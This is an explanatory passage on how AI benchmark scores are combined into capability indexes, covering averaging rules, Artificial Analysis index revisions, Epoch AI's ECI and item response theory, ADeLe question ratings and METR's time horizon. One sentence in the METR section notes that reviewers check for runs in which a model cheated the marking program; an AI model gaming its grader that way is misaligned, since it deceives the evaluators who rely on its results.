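The usual average is the arithmetic mean, which adds up the scores and divides by their number. The geometric mean multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. Other options are to report only the lowest score, or to rank the models on each benchmark and average the ranks. Here are all four rules applied to the same invented models:

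| Year | Coding | Maths | Memory | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 20 | 4 | 20 | 14.2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 5 | 35 | 22.9 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 75 | 65 | 10 | 50 | 36.5 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 80 | 75 | 40 | 65 | 62.1 | 40 | 1 |

The arithmetic mean rises by exactly 15 points a year. The geometric mean grows by 60–70% a year, which is close to exponential. The lowest score barely changes for two years and then quadruples.

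With an arithmetic mean, a 10-point gain counts the same on any benchmark, so a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. With a geometric mean, equal proportional gains count the same, so going from 4% to 8% on memory counts as much as going from 40% to 80% on coding. Using the lowest score makes sense if a job needs every skill, but progress outside the weakest area doesn't change the result.

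Mean rank falls in a straight line here, as it would for any series in which each model beats the last on every benchmark, so it can't show whether progress is speeding up. A model's mean rank also gets worse as better models come out, even though the model hasn't changed.

The choice between arithmetic and geometric means is an old problem in computing. Fleming and Wallace (1986) argued in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* that the geometric mean is the right way to average normalised computer speeds, where each result is divided by that of a reference machine, because the arithmetic mean depends on the choice of reference.

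When we divide AI models' benchmark scores by a baseline model's scores and take the arithmetic mean, the choice of baseline can change which model looks better. Suppose model P scores 20 and 40 on two benchmarks, and model Q scores 40 and 20. If we divide by P's scores, Q's results are 2 and 0.5, with an arithmetic mean of 1.25, so Q looks 25% better. If we divide by Q's scores instead, P looks 25% better. The geometric mean is √(2 × 0.5) = 1 in both cases, so the models tie whichever baseline we use.

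Normalising also affects trends. If we divide the scores in domains X and Y by the year 1 model's scores, the arithmetic mean grows 4.9-fold over the four years, but only 3.0-fold if we divide by the year 4 model's. The geometric mean grows 3.9-fold either way.

This makes the geometric mean a good choice when ratios between scores are meaningful, as they are for running times but often aren't for raw scores. A model that rises from 2% to 4% on a 100-question benchmark has solved two more questions, perhaps by luck, but the geometric mean treats this as a doubling. A single score of zero also makes the geometric mean zero.

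### Ten domains and a penalty for weakness

The effect of the averaging rule is easy to see in a proposed measure of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide this into ten domains, based on a theory of human intelligence, and give each one 10% of the total:

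| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain comes from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Someone interested only in text could leave out those two domains and rescale the other eight to 100%. GPT-4 would then score 34% and GPT-5 59%, a gain of 25 points.

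In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting the domains equally. A system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on long-term memory storage gets 9 points from those two domains, the same as a system that scores 90% on knowledge and 0% on speed gets from its two. Reynolds argues that these failures aren't equivalent, because a system that can't retain anything new lacks something essential to general intelligence.

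Hendrycks and colleagues describe their weights as "one of many possible configurations" and warn that the total could be misleading, because a system could score 90% overall while having a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the averaging rule instead of the weights. Fourati uses the generalised mean,

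*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = ((1/*n*) Σ *s*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>)<sup>1/*p*</sup>,

where *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the score in domain *i*. When *p* is 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. Lower values of *p* penalise uneven profiles more heavily, and in the limit of minus infinity only the lowest score counts. Fourati's final measure is the average of *M*<sub>*p*</sub> over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. The calculations start from a total of 58% for GPT-5, a point above the figure in the table:

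| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over *p* from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

The penalty shrinks the gain from 31 points to 17, but raises the ratio of the later score to the earlier one from 2.1 to 3.4. A straight line through the two arithmetic means would reach 100% in late 2028, and one through Fourati's two scores would reach it in 2036. Changing only the averaging rule therefore moves the date by more than seven years, although two models are far too few for a forecast.

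GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% also depends on how zeros are handled. GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage, which would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. A floor of 1% would raise the mean to about 39%, and a floor of one billionth would lower it to about 8%. Nobody can measure memory finely enough to determine which floor is right.

The same sensitivity would make the geometric mean jump once a model had some long-term memory. Fourati considers a future model identical to GPT-5 except for a score of 30% in memory storage. The arithmetic mean would rise from 58% to 61%, and the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%. Whether that counts as a breakthrough depends on how badly the lack of memory was holding back the model's other abilities, which has to be tested empirically and can't be settled by choosing an averaging rule.

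Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Fourati cites these scores in support of the stricter measure, since its 24% for GPT-5 is closer to them than 58% is. This is weak evidence, because the designers of ARC-AGI-2 could have made the puzzles easier or harder, which would have changed the percentages without any change in GPT-5.

### Replacing saturated benchmarks

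An index that runs for several years has to replace its benchmarks as they saturate. Suppose a model scores 95%, 90% and 70% on three benchmarks, for an average of 85%. If we replace the first benchmark with a harder one on which the model scores 20%, its average falls to 60% even though the model hasn't changed.

The slope changes as well. Suppose the next model scores 97%, 92% and 80% on the old benchmarks and 50% on the new one. Its average is 4.7 points higher than its predecessor's on the old set and 14 points higher on the new set. We could hide the drop by adding a constant to every average on the new set, but the line would then become three times as steep where the two sets join, and the next model's adjusted average would be 99%.

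The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shows how this works in practice. It is a weighted average that its publisher revises often. According to the Artificial Analysis methodology, version 5.0.1 has nine components in four categories:

| Category | Components and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
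| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt (hard subset) 10% |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

How much each component affects the index depends on how its score is scaled as well as on these percentages. AA-Briefcase, a set of long office projects with an official weight of 15%, gives each model an Elo rating based mostly on comparisons with other models' work. Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula (Elo − 500)/2000, so an extra 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. If the formula divided by 1,000 instead, the same improvement would add 1.5 points, even with the same official weight.

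The index changed its set of benchmarks five times in 2026, and by October none of January's components remained in its original form. Version 4.0, released in January, dropped three older benchmarks and added three new ones. The technology news site The Decoder reported at the launch that the best models scored at most 50 points, down from 73 on the previous version. By early June, the best score on version 4.0 had risen to at least 61.

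Then came version 4.1, which gave more weight to tasks in which a model works through many steps with tools. It also removed a saturated benchmark and replaced several others with harder versions. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) preserves a list of scores from 7 June, and Artificial Analysis (2026) published new ones on 16 June:

| Model | Before (7 June) | After (16 June) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
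| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 | 11.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | 10.7 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | 7.5 |

Claude Opus 4.8's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 4 points to 10 in nine days. No single correction would restore the old scores, because some models lost twice as many points as others.

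Testing the same models on both versions does at least allow us to link them. The simplest link adds the average drop, 8.6 points, to every new score. But the six scores are also about 1.6 times as spread out on the new version, measured by their standard deviation, so later progress would look faster than it would have on the old one. A better link matches both the average and the spread:

new score = 47.8 + 1.58 × (old score − 56.5).

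Even this predicts a score of 40 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is off by 4 points. Six models are also too few to estimate the stretch reliably. For instance, the gap between the top two hardly changed.

Version 5, in October, stretched the scale again, widening gaps even between settings of the same model. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's lowest and highest effort settings, which control how much work it does on each task, doubled from 10 points to 20. When Artificial Analysis announced version 5, the best open-weight model (one whose developer lets anyone download it, or plans to) was 12 points behind the leader, up from 3 on version 4.3. A chart that joined the two versions would show open-weight models suddenly falling behind.

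Some of the extra distance came from the choice of tests. The open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored highest on Terminal-Bench but trailed the overall leader, Claude Opus 5.5, by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science and 31 on HLE-Diamond. After weighting, these two benchmarks, both new to the index, account for about 7 of the 12 points.

For this reason, Raschka keeps scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields in a gallery of AI models. By 2 November, only 15 of the gallery's 110 entries had a version 5.0 total. Linking two versions requires models with scores on both, so after every switch the trend line depends on which models the publisher retests.

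The blogger datamager tried to repair the series after noticing that the top score had fallen from 69 in August 2025 to 61 in the summer of 2026, although the best models had plainly improved. The method borrows from the SAT, the American university entrance exam, whose scores stay comparable when the questions change. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and keeps older models' scores fixed. On the resulting scale, the frontier rises throughout. Adding new benchmarks didn't change old scores, but the method guarantees this by design, so it isn't evidence that the scale has equal intervals.

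Frequently replacing benchmarks can also keep a trend from levelling off. Publishers usually add benchmarks on which current models have plenty of room to improve, so the average keeps drawing on benchmarks that are on the steep part of their S-curves.

### Diverse benchmarks and unstable rankings

A broad index should include very different kinds of task, but this makes its ranking less stable. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Zhang and Hardt treat tasks as voters and models as candidates in an election. Any sensible voting system gives the same result when all the voters agree, but the result depends on the system when they disagree.

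Mean rank is especially fragile. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three:

| Task | Order with two models | Order with four models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | B, A | B, C, D, A |

With two models, A's mean rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A is ahead. We then add C and D, which are worse than B on every benchmark. A's mean rank becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead even though neither A's nor B's scores have changed.

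Arrow's impossibility theorem states that, with three or more candidates (such as AI models), no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that adding a third candidate shouldn't change the order of the first two. Averages of scores meet this condition, since a model's average doesn't depend on the other models tested, but they are sensitive to the scale and weight of each task.

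Zhang and Hardt measured the trade-off between diversity and stability in seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. They measured diversity by how much the order of the models differed from task to task, and sensitivity by how much the overall ranking could shift after changes that ought to be irrelevant. More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. Designers can make a leaderboard more stable by choosing similar tasks, but it is then a weaker measure of general capability.

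### The case for simple averages

Despite these problems, a simple average is easy to check. Anyone with the component scores can recompute the total, try other weights and see which benchmark caused a change. Tracing 7 of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 12 points to two benchmarks took only a few multiplications. A statistical model that estimates each benchmark's difficulty requires more assumptions, and its estimates for old AI models can shift when new results arrive. An old model's average doesn't change if the benchmarks and weights stay fixed.

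Publishing a score for every benchmark lets other people build a better measure. datamager could reconstruct the trend only because Artificial Analysis publishes these scores. The average is often good enough for comparing models on the same version of an index, especially if one model leads on nearly every component.

Simple averages are much less suitable for long trends. Artificial Analysis still ranks current models with the weighted average, but its trends page plots progress over time with a separate Progress Index, launched alongside version 5. That index uses item response theory, which was developed to compare students who had taken exams of different difficulty, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains.

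## Placing many benchmarks on one estimated scale

Averaging requires every model to take every test, and it counts a point on an easy benchmark the same as a point on a hard one. Item response theory avoids both problems by estimating the difficulty of the tests along with the ability of the test-takers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI, with models in place of students and whole benchmarks in place of exam questions. The ECI uses this approach.

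### From scores to distances

The method assumes that each benchmark follows the S-curve from the sensor model:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>).

Each model *m* has a capability *C*<sub>*m*</sub>, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D*<sub>*b*</sub> (the capability at which a model scores 50%) and a slope α<sub>*b*</sub>. The slope, also called the benchmark's discrimination, is steepest when all the tasks are about equally hard.

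The curve σ is the link function, which turns the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score. We can also run it backwards to turn a score *s* into a gap:

*C* − *D* = ln(*s*/(1 − *s*))/α.

Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1 and model Q scores 88% on it. Q's odds of success are 88 to 12, or 7.3 to 1. The natural logarithm of 7.3 is 2.0, so Q is 2 units above the benchmark. Model P scores 27%, which gives odds of 0.37 to 1 and a logarithm of −1.0, so P is 1 unit below the benchmark and 3 units below Q. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, the same scores would put the models 1.5 units apart.

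### Linking models that never took the same test

Now suppose that Q also takes a harder benchmark, which a third model, R, takes as well:

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 27% | not tested |
| Q | 88% | 27% |
| R | not tested | 88% |

If both slopes are 1, Q is 3 units above P and R is 3 units above Q, so R is 6 units above P even though they share no benchmark. Q's two scores also show that benchmark 2 is 3 units harder than benchmark 1.

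In practice, the slopes are unknown too, and estimating them requires scores from several models on the same benchmarks. If two models that are 3 units apart score 73% and 27% on another benchmark, that benchmark's slope must be 2/3, because at a slope of 1 those scores would imply a gap of 2 units.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairings. They left out models with three or fewer scores because those have too few links to the rest. No set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes reproduces every score, because real scores are inconsistent with one another. Ho and colleagues therefore used least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors, and added a small penalty to discourage extreme values.

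The fit has 255 parameters: 179 model capabilities, 38 benchmark difficulties and 38 slopes. Two are set by convention, which leaves 253 to estimate, or about one for every five scores. The fit uses no information about when a model came out or how much computing power went into it.

### Zero, unit and anchors

We need the two conventions because the equation depends only on α(*C* − *D*). This product stays the same if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every slope. The scores alone therefore don't determine where zero is or how large a unit is.

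Ho and colleagues set the scale's zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, for expected WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year.

The published ECI stretches and shifts this scale to fit its two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Ho and colleagues' results, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81, 0.84 units below GPT-5. If those 0.84 units become 20 points, one original unit equals about 24 points. GPT-4 then scores 125, and the frontier rises by about 13 points a year. Different anchors would change these numbers but not the order of the models or the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

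In November 2026 Epoch AI's Alexander Barry and Emilia Álvarez introduced a Bayesian version of the index, which estimates a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best one. Epoch AI now publishes the average of each model's range with a 90% interval. o3's score is 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are set by definition. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

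The Bayesian version also assumes that scores scatter less near 0% and 100%, with a standard deviation proportional to √(*s*(1 − *s*)). The uncertainty in a model's estimated capability is then about 2.3 times as large at a score of 95% as at 50%, compared with about five times in Ihle and Bynke's sensor model. Extreme scores still provide little information about capability, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

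Because the fit estimates everything jointly, a new result for one model can change the scores of others. o3 scored 144.3 in the early data set and 147.1 in the later one. The 2.8-point difference equals over two months of progress at 14 points a year.

### Whether the intervals are equal

Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale. On any one benchmark, this means that each extra point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, *e*<sup>α</sup>, where α is the benchmark's slope. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a gain of 10 points multiplies the odds by about 8. For a model that moves from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from about 25% to 72%. Moving from 100 to 110 multiplies the odds by the same factor, but the expected score rises only from 0.007% to 0.06%. The two gains are equal on the ECI scale, but they may not be equally impressive.

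The factor also varies between benchmarks. WeirdML has the same difficulty as ARC-AGI but a slope of only 0.08, so 10 ECI points roughly double the odds. A model needs about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, compared with about 13 on ARC-AGI.

We can rewrite the equation so that capability grows exponentially, without changing any of its predictions. Let *c* = *e*<sup>*C*</sup> and *d* = *e*<sup>*D*</sup>. Then

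score = *c*<sup>α</sup>/(*c*<sup>α</sup> + *d*<sup>α</sup>).

The expected score now depends on the ratio of capability to difficulty rather than their difference. The frontier rises by 0.55 units a year on the original scale and by 73% a year on the new one, since *e*<sup>0.55</sup> is 1.73. Benchmark results give no reason to prefer either scale, because both predict the same scores.

A different link function would change the predictions, so benchmark results could in principle favour one over another. Ho and colleagues tried a clipped straight line, on which the score rises evenly with capability until it reaches 100%. Here are the gaps in capability that each curve assigns to the same changes in score, in units that make the first gap equal to 1:

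| Change in score | S-curve | Clipped line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 73% to 88% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 88% to 95% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The two curves give estimates of the last step that differ by a factor of three, yet they fit the data almost equally well. The clipped line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the S-curve 86.4%. The Akaike information criterion, another measure of fit, was slightly better for the S-curve. The available scores are too few and too noisy to show which set of intervals is right.

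The disagreement between curves is smaller for the index as a whole than for a single benchmark, because a model near the top of one benchmark is usually in the middle of another. The broad rise in capability would probably appear with any reasonable choice of curve. But agreement on the broad trend is only weak evidence that the distances between scores are right. ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks, yet ranks are unsuitable for measuring the pace of progress. If a company split one large upgrade into ten small releases, the top rank would rise by ten places instead of one.

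Both curves that Ho and colleagues use also require a stronger assumption, that the curves for different benchmarks differ only in position and steepness. There is no obvious reason why science questions and long programming tasks should have curves of the same shape. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, we could stretch any part of the capability scale and reshape the curves to compensate, without changing the predictions. The data would then determine only the order of the models.

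### Stricter and looser models

One response is to use the stricter Rasch model, which requires every test to have the same slope. A gain of one unit then multiplies an AI model's odds of success by the same factor on every test. Apart from noise, the distance between two AI models also no longer depends on which tests they took.

Requiring benchmarks to have matching slopes gives the scale's intervals a definite meaning, but existing benchmarks don't meet this condition. The slope of ARC-AGI, for example, is 2.6 times that of WeirdML. Researchers would have to discard many benchmarks or build new ones with matching slopes, and which ones they kept would affect what the scale measured.

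Even a perfect Rasch scale would measure only the odds of answering test questions correctly. Inferring the ability behind the answers would still require separate justification.

A Mokken model assumes less, requiring only that more capable AI systems have higher expected scores on every test. The curve relating capability to expected score can differ from test to test, so many more benchmarks qualify. But the model only ranks the systems, so we can't use it to say whether progress is speeding up.

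The ECI allows benchmarks to have different slopes, so a one-point gain doesn't correspond to the same change in odds on every benchmark. The spacing of its scale also comes from an assumed curve that the data barely test. This is a strong objection to reading ECI points as equal amounts of capability. It matters much less for predicting a model's score on one of the benchmarks, because any rescaling that changes the curves to match gives the same prediction.

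### How the choice of benchmarks affects the scale

Even with estimated difficulties, the measured pace of progress depends on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues refitted the scale 100 times, dropping a random selection of benchmarks each time. The median pace was 0.54 units a year, close to the original 0.55, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The top of that range is about 50% faster than the bottom.

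The result is reassuring about the direction of the trend and moderately reassuring about its pace. But all 100 fits drew on the same 38 benchmarks, which Ho and colleagues think probably lean towards areas like mathematics and reasoning. Dropping some of these benchmarks at random can't show how the trend would look with many more tests of skills such as negotiation or editing.

The fit also weights benchmarks implicitly. As with a simple average, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence, although the questions and answers are the same. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises because they use one average score per benchmark instead of the result on each question. MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions count as one benchmark, while FrontierMath, with a few hundred, appears in Epoch AI's data as two. Fitting the results on individual questions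 would avoid the problem, but many benchmarks don't publish them.

Benchmark designers also choose tasks that separate current models, so the skills tested change as models improve. Suppose models improve by 2 units a year in mathematics and 1 unit a year in writing. If the easier benchmarks test both skills equally and the harder ones test only mathematics, the index will rise by about 1.5 units a year at first and 2 units a year later. It will show a speed-up even though both skills improve at a constant rate.

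Many benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are also the main strengths of reasoning models. These newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. The change in benchmarks might explain part of the faster rise in the ECI since 2024, although the models themselves may also have improved faster.

The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is particularly uncertain. When almost every model scores close to zero, the scores lie on the flat part of the S-curve. Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate difficulty in this case. The estimate becomes more reliable only after some models start to do well.

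Developers might also train their models for particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues divided benchmarks released since 2024 into those for which a leading developer had reported a score and those for which none had. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is less than three months of progress at 0.55 units a year. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 9 benchmarks in one group and 10 in the other, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect.

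### The case for a single number

Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe a model. They used one because it was the simplest option and they wanted to see whether it would work anyway, which it does in several respects.

A single capability number for each model predicts its benchmark scores fairly well. On average, it explained 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. One number could not do this if models' abilities in mathematics, coding and reading were unrelated.

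The fit also ranks models plausibly, placing GPT-5 above o3 and o3 above GPT-4, as most users would. The results change little when a different benchmark sets the zero and the unit, or when the number of scores a model needs to be included changes. The estimates also closely track the logarithm of METR's time horizon, although the fit uses no information about how long tasks take people.

A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argued that the ECI is a broader measure than time horizons, which come mainly from software tasks. The ECI can also use results that others have already published, so it costs far less than timing human experts.

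This evidence supports treating "more capable in general" as a meaningful description of today's language models. A model with a much higher ECI will probably do better on most text benchmarks, including many it hasn't been tested on. None of the evidence establishes that the ECI scale has equal intervals.

### The general factor and "Claudiness"

Similarly, people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise the shared part as a general factor, *g*. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for an equivalent in AI by running a principal component analysis on the data behind the ECI. This technique finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining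 variation as possible, and so on.

The first component captured about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even. Among the 12 benchmarks with the most weight, they ranged from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond. The component therefore resembles a general capability score, even though the method doesn't assume that one exists.

The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant when Burnham compared it with random data. It gave positive weight to tasks in which a model operates a computer or works through many steps, and negative weight to vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, so Burnham called it "Claudiness". GPT-5 was among the five lowest.

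Ho and colleagues found traces of the same pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability number predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

Researchers disagree about how many components there are. *ADELE technical blog* notes that Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found a single general factor the same year. It attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, since an analysis can't find an ability that none of the tests measures.

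Finding a general factor also doesn't show what causes it. Burnham describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, tasks that look unrelated depend on one underlying ability, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. If mathematics and writing scores each rose by 10 points a year for unrelated reasons, they would still be perfectly correlated across models from different years, much as shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children of different ages.

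Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer use, and its models didn't become equally strong at advanced mathematics without further work. A better test would check whether scores on tasks unlike anything in the training data still follow general capability. Outsiders can't easily run this test because they don't know what the training data contain.

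The answer affects how far we can trust the ECI beyond its own benchmarks. In the deep world, a 10-point rise would mean better performance even on tasks no developer had considered, while in the contingent world it would mostly indicate better performance on the kinds of task developers had worked on.

Burnham's analysis may also make the data look more uniform than they are. Many scores were missing, and Burnham filled each gap with an estimate based on the five most similar models, which tends to strengthen existing patterns.

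A general factor found among language models may not apply to people. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI but little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the reverse. A single ranking of benchmarks by difficulty can't describe both groups, so adding people to the ECI requires either leaving out some benchmarks or using more than one number.

### Separate scales for mathematics, software and cybersecurity

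Epoch AI also publishes indexes for mathematics and software. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that both indexes keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit, but re-estimate models' capabilities using only scores from the relevant field. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

These indexes show the Claude pattern more directly. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude scored higher in software than their general ECI would suggest, and lower in mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since it was under a point for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

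The domain indexes can't be used to compare the pace of progress between fields, because each uses the same anchors as the general ECI. If models had improved twice as much in mathematics as in software between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, both indexes would still show a gain of exactly 20 points. Epoch AI warns against comparing long-term trends for this reason. The indexes can still show a one-off jump, or a family of models moving from below average to above average in a field.

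Cybersecurity needs a separate procedure because the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI adds 34 of them, fits all the benchmarks together, and estimates each model's cybersecurity score from that fit.

A more ambitious approach is to estimate several abilities from all the benchmarks at once. One such statistical model estimates abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, performance on long computer-based tasks, and performance on older question-and-answer tests. It predicted held-out scores better than a version with a single ability, but the data were barely sufficient. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed on one set only after the researchers assumed, for instance, that each new release in a family of AI models is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs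 placed the human reference groups differently.

### Rating the questions instead

All these methods infer a test's difficulty from how well models do on it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduces ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), in which a language model instead reads each question and rates its demands on 18 dimensions, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular subjects. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version covers 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, for a total of 289,944 ratings.

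Each dimension has written descriptions of its levels, from 0 up to 5 or more. For most kinds of knowledge, level 1 is what people learn in elementary school, level 3 is what they learn in high school, and level 5 is what they learn in graduate education or beyond. For spatial reasoning, copying text from one document to another is level 0, and predicting where a thrown ball will land in a light wind is level 3.

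To score a model on a dimension, the researchers take the questions for which no other dimension has a higher rating and fit an S-curve to the model's results. The model's score is roughly the rating at which it gets half of these questions right. Someone can then say that a model handles undergraduate chemistry but struggles with graduate chemistry. This description is much easier to interpret than an ECI of 145.

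The ratings also help with two problems of the ECI. A model's score doesn't change when other models are added, because the ratings base a question's difficulty on its description rather than on models' results. We can also check what a benchmark demands without relying on its name. Many "reasoning" benchmarks also require a lot of knowledge, or leave out parts of the reasoning they are supposed to test.

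Researchers have scored 21 language models this way. When they combined the 18 dimensions into ten groups and plotted the best scores by release date, the trend was close to a straight line for every group except the one for attention and searching through text. By 2025, the best models were above level 5 in every group.

Straight lines in ten separate groups are evidence that progress has been broad, rather than limited to one or two skills that pull up an average. They are weaker evidence that progress has been linear, because the levels are conventions too. There is no particular reason why the step from elementary school to middle school should equal the step from an undergraduate degree to graduate study. One dimension, volume, is based on a physical unit, time. Above its lowest levels, each step means that a competent person would need about ten times as long, so a straight line there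 corresponds to exponential growth in the length of tasks.

The scoring method can also misplace a model with uneven abilities. Suppose a question is rated 4 for mathematics and 3 for natural science, and a model is excellent at mathematics but knows almost no science. The model will probably fail the question, but the failure will count only against its mathematics score, because mathematics has the higher rating.

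The data also cover only text-based tests without tools, and none of the 21 models is from the Claude family. No question has a rating above 5, so the scores of the strongest models depend on how often they miss questions below their level and on how far we extend the fitted curve.

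## Measuring capability in hours of human work

The time horizon measures AI capability in a familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to finish a task. METR introduced this metric in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

### From human times to a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can mark automatically. The January 2026 version of its suite has 228 of them, from three collections:

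| Collection | Tasks | Content |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | Short single steps in software work |
| HCAST | 157 | Longer problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity |
| RE-Bench | 5 | Machine learning research problems |

METR then times people on the tasks. According to METR, they are contractors who average about five years' relevant experience, get much the same instructions and tools as the AI models, and work as fast as they can. About four people usually attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in 1 hour and another in 4 hours, the task counts as 2 hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

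Next, METR runs each AI model on every task, typically six to eight times, and marks each run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the marking program. The model's working time doesn't count towards its horizon, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

METR then fits an S-curve to each model's results:

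*p* = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*)) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>).

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*. The fit estimates *h* and β separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the ECI's equation with the logarithm of human time in place of a benchmark's difficulty. For a model with a horizon of 60 minutes, two different slopes give these chances:

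| Task length | β = 1 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% | 84% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 70% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 30% |
| 15 hours | 6% | 16% |

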